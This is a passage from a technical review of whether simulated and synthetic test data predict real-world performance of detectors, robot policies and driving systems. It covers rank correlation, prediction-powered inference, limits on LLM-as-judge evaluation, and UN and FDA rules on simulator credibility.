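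size = (w/W) × (h/H),

where w and h are the width and height of the box around the object, and W and H are those of the image. For each kind of scene, they took the size below which a quarter of the real objects fell. If the synthetic objects had matched, about 25% of them would have been that small. The actual figures were 1.05% for illegal parking, 0.78% for illegal fishing and 0.35% for water rescue. A swimmer seen from a high-flying drone covers very few pixels, so these images would hardly test whether a detector can find one.

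### When scores differ but the choice survives

Zhi and colleagues also examined whether synthetic images lead to the same choice of model as real ones. In the first of two comparisons, they tested four systems for detecting debris on roads. They had 76 real images with 417 pieces of debris, and made 200 synthetic ones with 1,101 pieces by using an image generator to add debris to frames from drone videos. Both sets averaged about 5.5 pieces per image. Software and then a person rejected bad images, one annotator drew a box around each piece of debris, and another checked the boxes.

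They scored each system with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of pieces it found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of pieces it missed. A detection counted if its box overlapped the correct one by at least half, measured as the area they shared divided by the area they covered together.

| System | F1, real images | F1, synthetic images | False alarms per real image | False alarms per synthetic image |
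|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

Every system scored lower on the synthetic images than on the real ones, so the synthetic images would be a poor basis for estimating F1 on real roads. But the systems ranked in the same order on both sets, so a team using either one would have chosen Gemini.

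The researchers bootstrapped both sets 10,000 times to see how much the order depended on which images they happened to have. Gemini came first every time in both. They called the order of two systems *preserved* if the 95% intervals for the difference were clearly on the same side of zero in both sets, *reversed* if they were clearly on opposite sides, and *unresolved* otherwise. The order was preserved for the three pairs that included Gemini and unresolved for the other three. When the researchers cut the synthetic set to 76 images, Gemini still always came first, but the full order matched the real one only 71% of the time.

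The drop in scores came mostly from false alarms. The systems found about the same number of pieces of debris per image in both sets, but Rex-Omni reported over five times as many that weren't there. The researchers don't explain why. The generator may have left small marks that look like debris, or it may have added realistic debris that the annotators missed, in which case some of the false alarms were correct detections. Looking at a sample of the false alarms could settle this.

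In the second comparison, the choice of detector did change. The researchers ran four detectors on 1,610 real images from VisDrone, a public set of drone photographs, and on the 446 synthetic images from their audit. They scored the detectors on eight kinds of road user, such as pedestrians, cars and vans, using average precision out of 100. This score is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws more accurate boxes.

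| Detector | Score, real images | Score, synthetic images | Rank, real | Rank, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 | 1 | 4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 | 2 | 1 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 | 3 | 2 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 | 4 | 3 |

All four detectors scored higher on the synthetic images. Faster R-CNN ranked first on real images but last on synthetic ones, while the other three kept their relative order. The shortage of small objects in the synthetic images might explain the higher scores, since small objects are harder to detect, but the researchers caution that the audit doesn't establish why the ranking changed.

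The ranking on real images may be partly chance, because the scores lie within about 2 points of one another and the researchers gave no confidence intervals. The two sets also show different scenes. VisDrone wasn't made to match scenes of fishing or water rescue, so real photographs of those scenes might have changed the ranking too. Still, the comparison shows that using the same eight labels isn't enough to make the two sets interchangeable.

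A team that picked RF-DETR because of the synthetic images would have lost only 1.3 points on VisDrone. A reversed ranking matters more when the two models' scores on real images are far apart.

### Rank correlation with few models

The usual way to summarise agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the second drone comparison, the differences are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so Σd² is 12 and ρ is −0.2.

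*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) applies this measure to three simulators for robot arms. The researchers tested five control programs, called policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The nine tasks included picking up objects, rotating them and opening things. The researchers varied the look of the scene, the positions of the objects, the wording of the instruction and the objects themselves. In total, they carried out 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 on a real robot.

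The rank correlation with the real robot, averaged over the kinds of change, was 0.40 for a simulator called SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. The correlation varied widely between kinds of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the wording changed (ρ = 1.0) but was unrelated to it when the look of the scene changed (ρ = 0.0).

With five policies, even a high correlation is weak evidence. REALM's best result was 0.9, for changed positions, which means its ranking differed from the real one by a single swap of neighbouring policies. Of the 120 possible orders, one matches the real order and four differ from it by one such swap, so a simulator that ranked policies at random would reach 0.9 or more about 4% of the time. Counting equally strong negative correlations as well gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold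 of 0.05. For a correlation of 0.7, the p-value is about 0.23.

The problem is worse with four models. The four road-debris systems ranked in the same order on real and synthetic images, but a random ranking would match once in 24 times, which also gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. The evidence that Gemini was the best of the four is much stronger, because it led by a wide margin on both sets of images.

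Averaging over several kinds of change helps less than it seems to, because the same five policies appear in every ranking. The real ranking is also uncertain. The researchers ran each policy five times per task and kind of change, or about 45 times per kind of change. With 45 runs, the standard error of a success rate can be over 7 percentage points, so two similar policies could easily change places if someone repeated the real test. Even a perfect simulator would therefore sometimes have a correlation below 1.

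The researchers also measured how much the ranking mistakes matter, using mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they find the largest gap in real success rates among the pairs that the simulator puts in the wrong order, then average these gaps over the policies. The result was 12.8 percentage points for SIMPLER, 6.0 for VLA-Arena and 3.0 for REALM, so REALM's mistakes were mostly between policies that perform about equally well.

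Comparing more models gives better evidence. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared 17 models on *SYNCR*, which tests whether a model can combine information from several simulated videos. Its ranking of the models correlated at 0.86 and 0.92 with their rankings on two tasks that use real videos. With 17 models, the 95% interval for the first figure is roughly 0.6 to 0.95. Larger models tend to do better on everything, but the correlations were still 0.78 and 0.87 after the researchers controlled for size. They point out that general skill at understanding video could also produce such correlations.

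A high correlation is also easier to reach when the models vary widely in ability, just as it was easier for Bloom's judges when the transcripts varied widely. Some of the 17 models scored no better than guessing. Among the top six models on SYNCR, the correlations calculated from the published scores are only about 0.5 and 0.2. Six models are too few for precise figures, but a developer usually has to choose among the leading candidates, and the correlations for all 17 models overstate how useful SYNCR is for that choice.

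*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) also uses correlation to judge generated language tests. It measures a test generator's effectiveness by how well models' scores on the generated questions correlate with their scores on a test that people wrote. It uses Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, so the result also wouldn't reveal if every model scored 20 points too high on the generated test.

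### Failing in the same way

A developer may use a test to decide what to fix, and then the ranking of models matters less than the pattern of failures. The robotics researchers measured this pattern by calculating how sensitive each policy was to each kind of change:

sensitivity = (best − S) / (best − worst),

where S is the policy's success rate under that kind of change, and "best" and "worst" are its highest and lowest success rates over all the kinds. The most harmful change for a policy scores 1 and the least harmful scores 0. These are the averages over the five policies:

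| Setting | Look of the scene | Positions | Wording | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

Unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble on the real robot and in REALM, while changed positions caused the most trouble in VLA-Arena. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have put too much work into handling changed positions and too little into unfamiliar objects.

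The simulators that ranked policies more accurately also produced more realistic patterns of failure, and the researchers conclude that a good simulator should make policies fail as they do in reality. Three simulators are too few to establish a general link, but the advice is still sensible, because a simulator could rank policies correctly and mislead developers about what to fix.

REALM's original test of changed positions moved only the objects around the one the robot had to pick up. A policy could therefore have passed by repeating a memorised movement. Before using the test, the researchers corrected it to move the target object as well.

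Lightly fine-tuning each policy on a few demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the simulated arm, also brought REALM's results closer to the real ones. The average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875. Some policies became worse at some tasks, but the purpose was to get them used to the simulator's unfamiliar look so that it would no longer distort the results.

Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the pattern of failures matched reality less closely than with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had learned to repeat the demonstrated movements and relied less on the instructions. The researchers compared these numbers of demonstrations using the same five policies, so the improvement might be smaller with other policies. A team with a different simulator would need its own real runs to find the right number.

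An earlier study, *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues, 2021), compared failures image by image, which requires only one model. The researchers took real street scenes in which people had labelled every pixel, and used a generator to create a new image from each set of labels. Each real image was thus paired with a synthetic one that had the same cars and pedestrians in the same places. They then ran a segmentation model on both images in each pair.

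For cars and pedestrians, the model's scores on the real and synthetic versions had a correlation of about 0.7, so it tended to do badly on the same scenes. But the researchers could usually tell from the model's output, using a simple set of rules, whether an image was real or synthetic, and this was even easier when they looked only at errors. The errors therefore differed in ways that the correlation did not show. Many of the differences were at the edges of objects, which the generator drew badly.

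### Synthetic weather and real weather

Software can add fog or snow to a photograph in a fraction of a second, but photographing real fog or snow means waiting for the weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' performance on the synthetic versions predicts their performance in real conditions. They scored roughly two dozen segmentation models, trained on ordinary street scenes, on photographs with 15 synthetic effects, such as blur, noise and snow, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

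Models' average scores over all the synthetic effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with their scores on the real photographs. The synthetic scores therefore account for about 58% (0.76 squared) of the variation between models. The researchers concluded that synthetic effects are a reliable substitute and that nobody needs to collect such photographs in the field.

The results for individual conditions don't support such a broad conclusion. Synthetic snow had a correlation of 0.87 with real snow, but synthetic fog had a correlation of only 0.35 with real fog, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. A carmaker choosing a model for foggy roads would learn little from the synthetic fog. The brightness effect makes images lighter, so its low correlation with night, 0.27, isn't surprising.

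How realistic an effect looked was a poor guide to how well it predicted the models' scores in real conditions. The synthetic snow looks unlike real snow to a person, yet it predicted scores well. A frost effect, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the photograph, predicted scores in real fog better than the fog effect did (0.68).

### How far agreement extends

Generated tests that agree with real ones do so for a particular task, set of models and range of conditions, and changing any of these can end the agreement. VLA-Arena ranked policies perfectly when instructions were reworded, but its ranking was useless when the scenery changed, even though the policies and tasks were the same. Similarly, synthetic snow was a good substitute for real snow, but synthetic fog was a poor substitute for real fog when tested on the same models.

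In the second drone comparison, the result depended on a single model. RF-DETR, YOLO11m and YOLOv8m ranked in the same order on real and synthetic images. If Zhi and colleagues had left out Faster R-CNN, the rank correlation would have been 1 instead of −0.2, and the synthetic images would have looked trustworthy. A team that has validated a generated test on existing models therefore has to check it again when a new kind of model is introduced.

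A small real sample can also make agreement look better than it is. Suppose a model scores 90% on both 100 real cases and 10,000 generated ones. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 6 points either way, so the true accuracy on real cases could be 84%. Finding no significant difference is good evidence of agreement only if the real sample is large enough to detect a difference that matters.

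All of these checks require some real data, but testers most want generated cases where they have none, as with Waymo's elephant. The closest substitute is to check similar conditions for which real data exists. A team that needs images of dense fog can first generate images of light and moderate fog, for which it has real photographs, and compare the model's scores on the generated and real images. If the scores agree, the team has some reason to trust the generated images of dense fog, but it is still assuming that the agreement extends to dense fog.

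## Combining many generated results with a few real ones

A tester with many generated results and a few real ones can use the real ones to estimate how far off the generated ones are, then subtract that error from the generated average. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this, called prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI estimates average performance and doesn't search for failures.

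### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Suppose a team wants to know how often a warehouse robot picks up an item successfully. It runs 100 real trials and recreates each one in a simulator, with the same item in the same position. The robot succeeds in 70 of the real trials and 78 of the simulated copies, so the simulator overstates the success rate by 8 percentage points. The team then simulates 10,000 more trials, drawing items and positions from the same mix as in the real trials, and the robot succeeds in 80% of them. Subtracting the 8 points gives an estimated real success rate of 72%.

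This is 2 points higher than the estimate from the real trials alone. The robot did slightly worse in the simulated copies (78%) than in the further simulations (80%), which suggests that the 100 real trials happened to be harder than average.

The general formula is

estimate = (λ/N) Σ gⱼ + (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − λgᵢ).

The first sum runs over the N further cases, which have only a generated result, g. The second runs over the n paired cases, which have both a generated result, g, and a real one, f. The weight λ sets how much the generated results count. The estimate of the robot's success rate is 72% with λ = 1 and 70% with λ = 0, which is the success rate among the real results alone.

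The estimate is unbiased even if the generated results are wrong. Let F be the true average of the real results and G the true average of the generated ones. Over many repetitions of the whole test, the first term averages λG and the second averages F − λG, so their sum averages F whatever G is. If every generated result were a success, the formula would add λ and then subtract it, leaving the real success rate.

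This argument requires that the paired cases and the further cases come from the same population, and that the tester choose λ without using the paired results. In practice, testers usually calculate λ from those results, which introduces a small bias.

The simulated results help only because each real trial has a matching simulation. If the team instead subtracted the average of the 10,000 further simulations from the real average and then added it back, the real average would not change. The patients that 3S Testing generates have no real counterparts, so a tester can't correct 3S Testing's estimates this way.

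### How much the cheap results add

PPI is closely related to control variates, an older technique for making simulation estimates more precise. In both, the gain depends on r, the correlation between the real and cheap results across cases. The best weight is

λ = N/(N + n) × Cov(f, g)/Var(g),

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. With this weight, the variance of the estimate is the variance from the real tests alone multiplied by

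1 − r² × N/(N + n).

Dividing n by this fraction gives the effective sample size, the number of real tests that would be equally precise without any cheap results. For 100 real tests, it is:

| Correlation r | 100 further cheap cases | 1,000 further cheap cases | Unlimited cheap cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 132 | 180 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 168 | 379 | 526 |
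| 0.99 | 196 | 917 | 5,025 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from 1,000 further simulations to an unlimited number adds the equivalent of only four real tests. The remaining uncertainty comes from measuring the simulator's error on just 100 pairs. A team in this position would gain more from improving the simulator or running more real tests.

This correlation measures how well the generated results predict which individual cases one system will pass. It differs from the correlation that testers use to compare rankings of models. A simulator could rank five robots perfectly and still fail to predict which items a particular robot will drop.

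The weight given to the generated results matters when their correlation with the real results, r, is low. If the real and generated results vary equally and there are unlimited generated cases, a fixed weight of 1 reduces the variance of the estimate only when r is above 0.5. At r = 0.3, it would increase the variance by 40%, while the best weight would reduce it by 9%.

### Guessed labels on real inputs

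Sometimes a tester has plenty of real inputs but few labels. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) apply PPI to this problem by having a model guess the missing labels. They tested the method on five image classifiers using ImageNet photographs, with a small random sample treated as labelled and the rest as unlabelled.

The generated result for each photograph was the classifier's confidence in its answer. A classifier that is 90% confident on average may be right only 80% of the time, and this difference can be estimated from the labelled photographs. Averaged over 250 random splits, the effective sample size was about 50% larger than the number of labelled photographs. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. Using the best weight also gave a much more accurate ranking of the five classifiers than using the labelled photographs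 alone.

Only the labels were synthetic in this experiment. The photographs were real and came from the population of interest, so the researchers didn't have to check that they showed possible cases in realistic proportions. AutoEval can therefore save specialists time on labeling, but it can't make up for missing photographs.

### Simulated copies of real tests

When the cases themselves are simulated, the tester has to build a simulated copy of each real test. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for an automated car by reconstructing recorded drives in software and running the same driving system in the reconstructions. The study had 138 pairs of real and simulated drives at intersections, plus 781 further simulated drives.

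They recorded how close the car came to another vehicle on each drive. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and adding the simulations cut the variance of the average by 83%. Matching this precision without simulations would have taken 807 real drives. On curved roads, with 75 pairs, the variance fell by 70%.

The correlation was probably so high because each copy had the same road, traffic and driving system as the original, and these largely determine the distance to the nearest car. Crashes are harder to predict. Luo and colleagues stress that their method estimates averages, and that testers must also examine rare, severe outcomes and known types of failure.

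Suppose a team used the method to estimate a crash rate, and none of its 138 pairs included a real or simulated crash. The measured error would be zero, so with λ = 1 the team would report the simulator's crash rate unchanged. But by the rule of three, 138 matching pairs show only that the simulator is wrong about fewer than roughly 2% of drives. If real crashes happen once in 100,000 drives, an error far smaller than 2% could make the estimate useless.

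The result was much less favourable for a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how closely it followed commands to move at a given speed, using 200 pairs and 400 further simulations. The correlation was only 0.07, and the simulations reduced the variance by less than 1%.

The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real result from the simulated result and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They report that without simulation, the same precision would have required 38% more real tests. That figure is based on comparing 200 real tests with 145 pairs, and it leaves out the 50 pairs used for training. Based on the researchers' own variances, the 200 pairs gave about as much precision as 212 real tests, a gain of 6%.

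Robots that handle objects are also hard to simulate, since a small error in friction or position can turn a success into a failure. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) developed SureSim, a method for testing such robots. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A real robot arm then tried to pick up each object and put it down in the right place, with partial marks for a successful grasp.

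They copied the camera positions, table and background into the simulator, adjusted the simulated lighting until the robot performed as well as possible there, and used the same random seed for both versions of a trial. They also simulated each trial from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaged the scores, so that a tiny error in position mattered less. These are the results with 60 pairs:

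| What the robot's control program had to do | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up many kinds of object after training only on a tomato | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Pick up many kinds of object from four starting positions, after training on seven objects | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same, without the hardest starting position | −0.05 | None |

Removing the hardest position removed most of the variation that the simulator could predict. The robot usually succeeded from the other three positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the smaller differences between them. A tester therefore can't measure a simulator's correlation once and assume it holds for every test.

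With a correlation of 0.72 and 700 further simulations, the formula gives an estimated saving of about 48%, nearly twice what SureSim achieved. SureSim uses a fixed weight of 1, and its confidence intervals are wider because they are guaranteed to be valid even for small samples. *Sim2Val* estimates its variance from the pairs, and with few pairs that estimate can be too low by chance. Badithela and colleagues tested intervals of this kind, using one simulator setting in place of reality, and found that adding simulations sometimes made the intervals contain the true average less often.

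SureSim's guarantee still depends on the pairs and the further simulations coming from the same population. For the further simulations, the researchers used about 2,100 objects from an existing library, after removing those unlike any of the real objects. If the library objects were easier to pick up than the real ones, the estimate would be too high. A team can partly check for this by comparing the simulated scores of the two sets of objects.

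In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in precision from simulation than the correlation between simulated and real results can explain. They estimated a robot control program's success rate from three sets of 20 real trials. The standard deviation of the three estimates was 11.5 percentage points without simulation and 2.6 with it. This reduction would normally require a correlation of about 0.97. Their published counts of real and simulated successes imply correlations of only about 0.3 and 0.5 for the two programs tested, which should reduce the standard deviation by less than 15%. Much of the apparent gain may be luck, because a standard deviation calculated from three numbers is very unreliable.

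### Results that have no pairs

Researchers can't always recreate a real test exactly in a simulator. In one experiment in *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to stack two blocks, and the researchers couldn't measure the blocks' positions accurately enough to do this. They instead trained a model to predict the robot's success from a photograph of the blocks taken before the robot moved.

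The researchers first trained the model on 5,000 simulated attempts by a robot, then on 100 real attempts. They also photographed 200 real arrangements of blocks without running the robot. The model's predictions for these photographs were the generated results, and the researchers used the real attempts to measure its error. They divided the real attempts into groups and predicted each group's results with a model trained on the other groups, so that no model predicted attempts it had trained on.

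X4Val can also use results from other places or older software. In one test, the researchers estimated a driving system's error in Germany, measured as the distance between its planned position after three seconds and the recorded one. They trained the prediction model partly on US results and applied it to nearly 87,000 German scenes. This cut the variance of the estimate by 15–20%, so 100 German tests gave about the same precision as 118 to 125 would have otherwise.

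Another experiment used results from five earlier versions of a driving system to help evaluate a sixth. This reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4%, so 200 tests of the new version gave about as precise an estimate as 325 would have without the earlier results. However, the experiment used closed-loop simulation in place of real driving, so it doesn't show that the method would work as well on roads.

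The US results and the older versions affect only the quality of the predictions. Every case that enters the final formula must come from the population the tester wants to know about. If American and German roads differ so much that the predictions are useless, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased.

### When the judge is no better than the model

For language models, the cheap result is often another model's verdict. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that such verdicts can at best halve the number of real labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses. The proof makes four assumptions:

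- The true result and the judge's verdict are both either pass or fail.
- The tester labels a random sample of cases and has no other information about the judge's errors.
- The estimate is unbiased.
- The judge agrees with the true result at least half the time, but no more often than the model passes.

The last assumption compares the judge's accuracy with the model's, which is fair if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

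For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. In the best case for the tester, the judge's mistakes are all false alarms, so it flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. The squared correlation between verdict and truth is then 0.44, which makes 100 real labels worth 180. Under the four assumptions, the squared correlation can never exceed 0.5, and no unbiased method can do better than PPI with the best weight, so 100 real labels can never be worth more than 200.

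High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the truth 90% of the time in this example, but its verdicts would contain no information about which answers were wrong.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two existing tests, one with multiple-choice questions and one with open-ended conversations. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, and on the multiple-choice test it was often far below two. Using the judge's confidence instead of a simple verdict raised the gain slightly above two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for a model better than the judge.

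The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, PPI can gain at most a factor of 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make 100 labels worth up to 400, and one that makes a tenth as many could make them worth up to 2,000. Dividing the cases into groups and sampling from each can also help, but the researchers found that this rarely gained more than a factor of two over ordinary sampling of the same kind.

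The proof applies to any easily generated pass-or-fail result, including a simulator's. Suppose a driving system completes 999 of every 1,000 real trips safely. A simulator that predicts the wrong outcome on at least one trip in 1,000 can at best double the value of the real trips. The safer the system, the more accurate the simulator has to be. *Sim2Val* could achieve a nearly sixfold gain because it measured distances, which vary on every drive.

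Later methods use different assumptions and don't overturn this result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the judge's verdicts with a formula from 1978 that also applies to medical screening. In terms of failures, it is

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

In the earlier example of a bank's AI agent, the judge caught 90% of improper transfers and wrongly flagged 5% of the other conversations, so it flagged 6.7% of all conversations. The formula gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%.

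The 1978 formula has an advantage when the labelled cases contain a different share of failures from the test set. Suppose the bank measured the judge's errors on a sample in which half the conversations were improper transfers. The judge would flag 47.5% of that sample, 2.5 points too few. PPI with a weight of 1 would add those 2.5 points to 6.7% and give 9.2%. The 1978 formula would still give 2%, as long as the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate were the same in both sets. That assumption would fail if the improper transfers in the labelled sample were more obvious than those in the test set.

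Lee and colleagues also asked when their method is more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough, though the strongest came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even a smaller judge was accurate enough, so the benefit depends on the task as well as the judge. Their estimate can vary more than the PPI estimate, so PPI might still help on Chatbot Arena.

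*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also describes a method that includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. A tester with reliable information about those rates could in principle exceed the factor of two, because the proof assumes no such information. The tester would still need evidence that the rates hold for the model being tested, because a new model may make mistakes that the judge has not encountered before.

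### Where there are no real cases

The correction is valid only for the population that the real pairs came from. Suppose a driving system completes 95% of simulated trips on dry roads without an error and 93% of real ones. The team measures this 2-point difference accurately on many pairs, all from dry roads. If it then simulates a million trips in snow and the system completes 90% without an error, the same correction gives 88%, but the dry-road pairs can't establish whether that figure is right.

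A million simulated trips would make the interval around 88% extremely narrow, but if the simulated snow is less slippery than real snow, the true figure could be 60%. The team could not detect this from its data, because the dry-road pairs contain no information about the simulator's error in snow. A generated test of an event that nobody has ever recorded has the same problem.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) multiplies the effective number of real cases, so it can't help when there are none. If the generated and real results have a correlation of 0.7, ten real trips in snow give about as precise an estimate as 20 would without PPI. With no real trips in snow, PPI can't make up for the missing evidence.

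If snow makes up 1% of driving and the team has 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, about ten of them will be in snow. The correction is valid for the system's average performance across all weather, but to estimate performance in snow alone, the team has to measure the simulator's error from only those ten pairs.

The team can deliberately run more of its real tests in snow. It then has to estimate the error separately for snowy and dry roads and weight each estimate by how common that condition is, or else reweight the individual tests, as in importance sampling. Badithela and colleagues suggest running more real tests where the simulator's errors are larger. A team first has to run some real tests in each condition to find out where those errors are.

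Even a few real tests can expose a badly wrong simulation. Suppose a simulation estimates that a model is correct on 88% of trips in snow, but the true figure is 60%. Ten real trips would then include, on average, four with errors. If the 88% estimate were right, four or more of the ten trips would have errors only about 2% of the time.

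## What regulators accept as evidence

In June 2026 WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The tools they use for virtual testing must also meet credibility criteria.

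The rules come in two versions with matching technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in a separate agreement, including the United States. Each of these countries still has to bring it into national law or explain why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

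### The safety case for an automated vehicle

Both versions require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The drafting group's Japanese co-chair told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, includes the meeting report in *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

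Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's paragraphs on choosing scenarios. A manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios, which must include normal driving, situations that need prompt action to avoid a crash, and faults such as a failed sensor. It must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide that the tests cover the operational design domain and its boundaries reasonably well. Assessors then check whether the virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the safety case.

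Real-world testing is one of the three kinds of testing the regulation requires, but a large mileage alone will not be enough. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, overstates its case when it writes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation.

The paragraphs Foretellix quotes contain no numerical target. The manufacturer proposes and defends one. A coarse list of attributes makes 100% coverage easy to reach, so an assessor would learn more from the list than from the coverage score.

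### What makes a simulator credible

Elliot London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, summarises the draft's demands on simulators. As London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, explains, manufacturers must document:

- what each simulation toolchain is suitable for, and its limitations
- its assumptions and sources of uncertainty
- estimates of its numerical error
- the results of validation tests, with an explanation of any differences between simulated and real results.

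An amendment that WP.29 adopted with the global regulation added an explicit paragraph on the scope and limitations of each toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The draft that London describes requires quality to be proportionate to the risk and sets no required level of realism, so a simulator can be accurate enough for one claim but not for another. Suppose track tests show that a simulator underestimates a car's stopping distance by up to 1.5 metres. If the simulated car stops four metres short of a pedestrian, that error doesn't matter. If it stops one metre short, the real car might hit the pedestrian, so the manufacturer needs a track test or a better simulator.

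*A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) notes that earlier UN rules on emergency braking, lane keeping and driver assistance already accept virtual tests if the manufacturer validates them against physical tests at the same facility. The driver-assistance regulation, available on EUR-Lex, has an annex on judging the credibility of a virtual toolchain. The EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles have similar criteria. They divide credibility into five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and conditions under test.

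These criteria are hard to apply consistently. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls the EU criteria a useful baseline but finds them general and qualitative. It also notes that they are designed for single models, whereas a driving simulator combines many, including models of tyres, cameras and other road users. Each model could pass its own check while their errors add up. If the simulated camera detects a child slightly too early and the simulated brakes work slightly too well, both errors make the car look safer than it is.

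Some simulated events, such as the tornadoes that the Waymo World Model can generate, are impractical to validate against physical tests. A safety case can include these scenarios to probe a system's behavior, but not to estimate its failure rate.

A guidance document will explain what evidence meets each requirement, without adding obligations. It is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs lists its possible adoption for March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 could enter into force. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a British paper from September that found that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. The European Commission has put the credibility and testing provisions on the agenda for further work.

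### Who checks the driving tests

Under Regulation No. 185, a national approval authority or its appointed testing organisation reviews the manufacturer's evidence and runs confirmatory tests. These tests can be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's capabilities, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an April explanation from the European Commission. A virtual confirmatory test can catch a manufacturer that chose easy scenarios or misreported its results. But if the authority uses the manufacturer's own simulator, the test will reproduce any error in the simulator's physics, and finding such an error requires testing a real vehicle.

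GlobalAutoRegs reports that SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed letting the authority name situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request further tests. This would help find gaps that the manufacturer's list of attributes doesn't show, since someone outside the company would be looking for them.

The global regulation leaves enforcement to each country. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation a safety case could become "a documentation exercise". The draft global regulation does require periodic internal and external audits of a manufacturer's safety management, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Such an audit can confirm that a company follows its procedures for validating a simulator, but it isn't a new test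 of the simulator's accuracy.

Vehicle regulators are also considering virtual tests for rules on other vehicle parts. At a workshop in May, participants agreed that virtual testing should remain an alternative to physical testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). They had not yet agreed on safety margins and levels of credibility.

### Simulated patients and the FDA

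The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its framework for assessing the credibility of computational models in medical device applications in November 2023. Under the framework, a company states the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. The company then rates the model's risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulation that helps choose which conditions to test in patients needs less supporting evidence than one that replaces a clinical trial.

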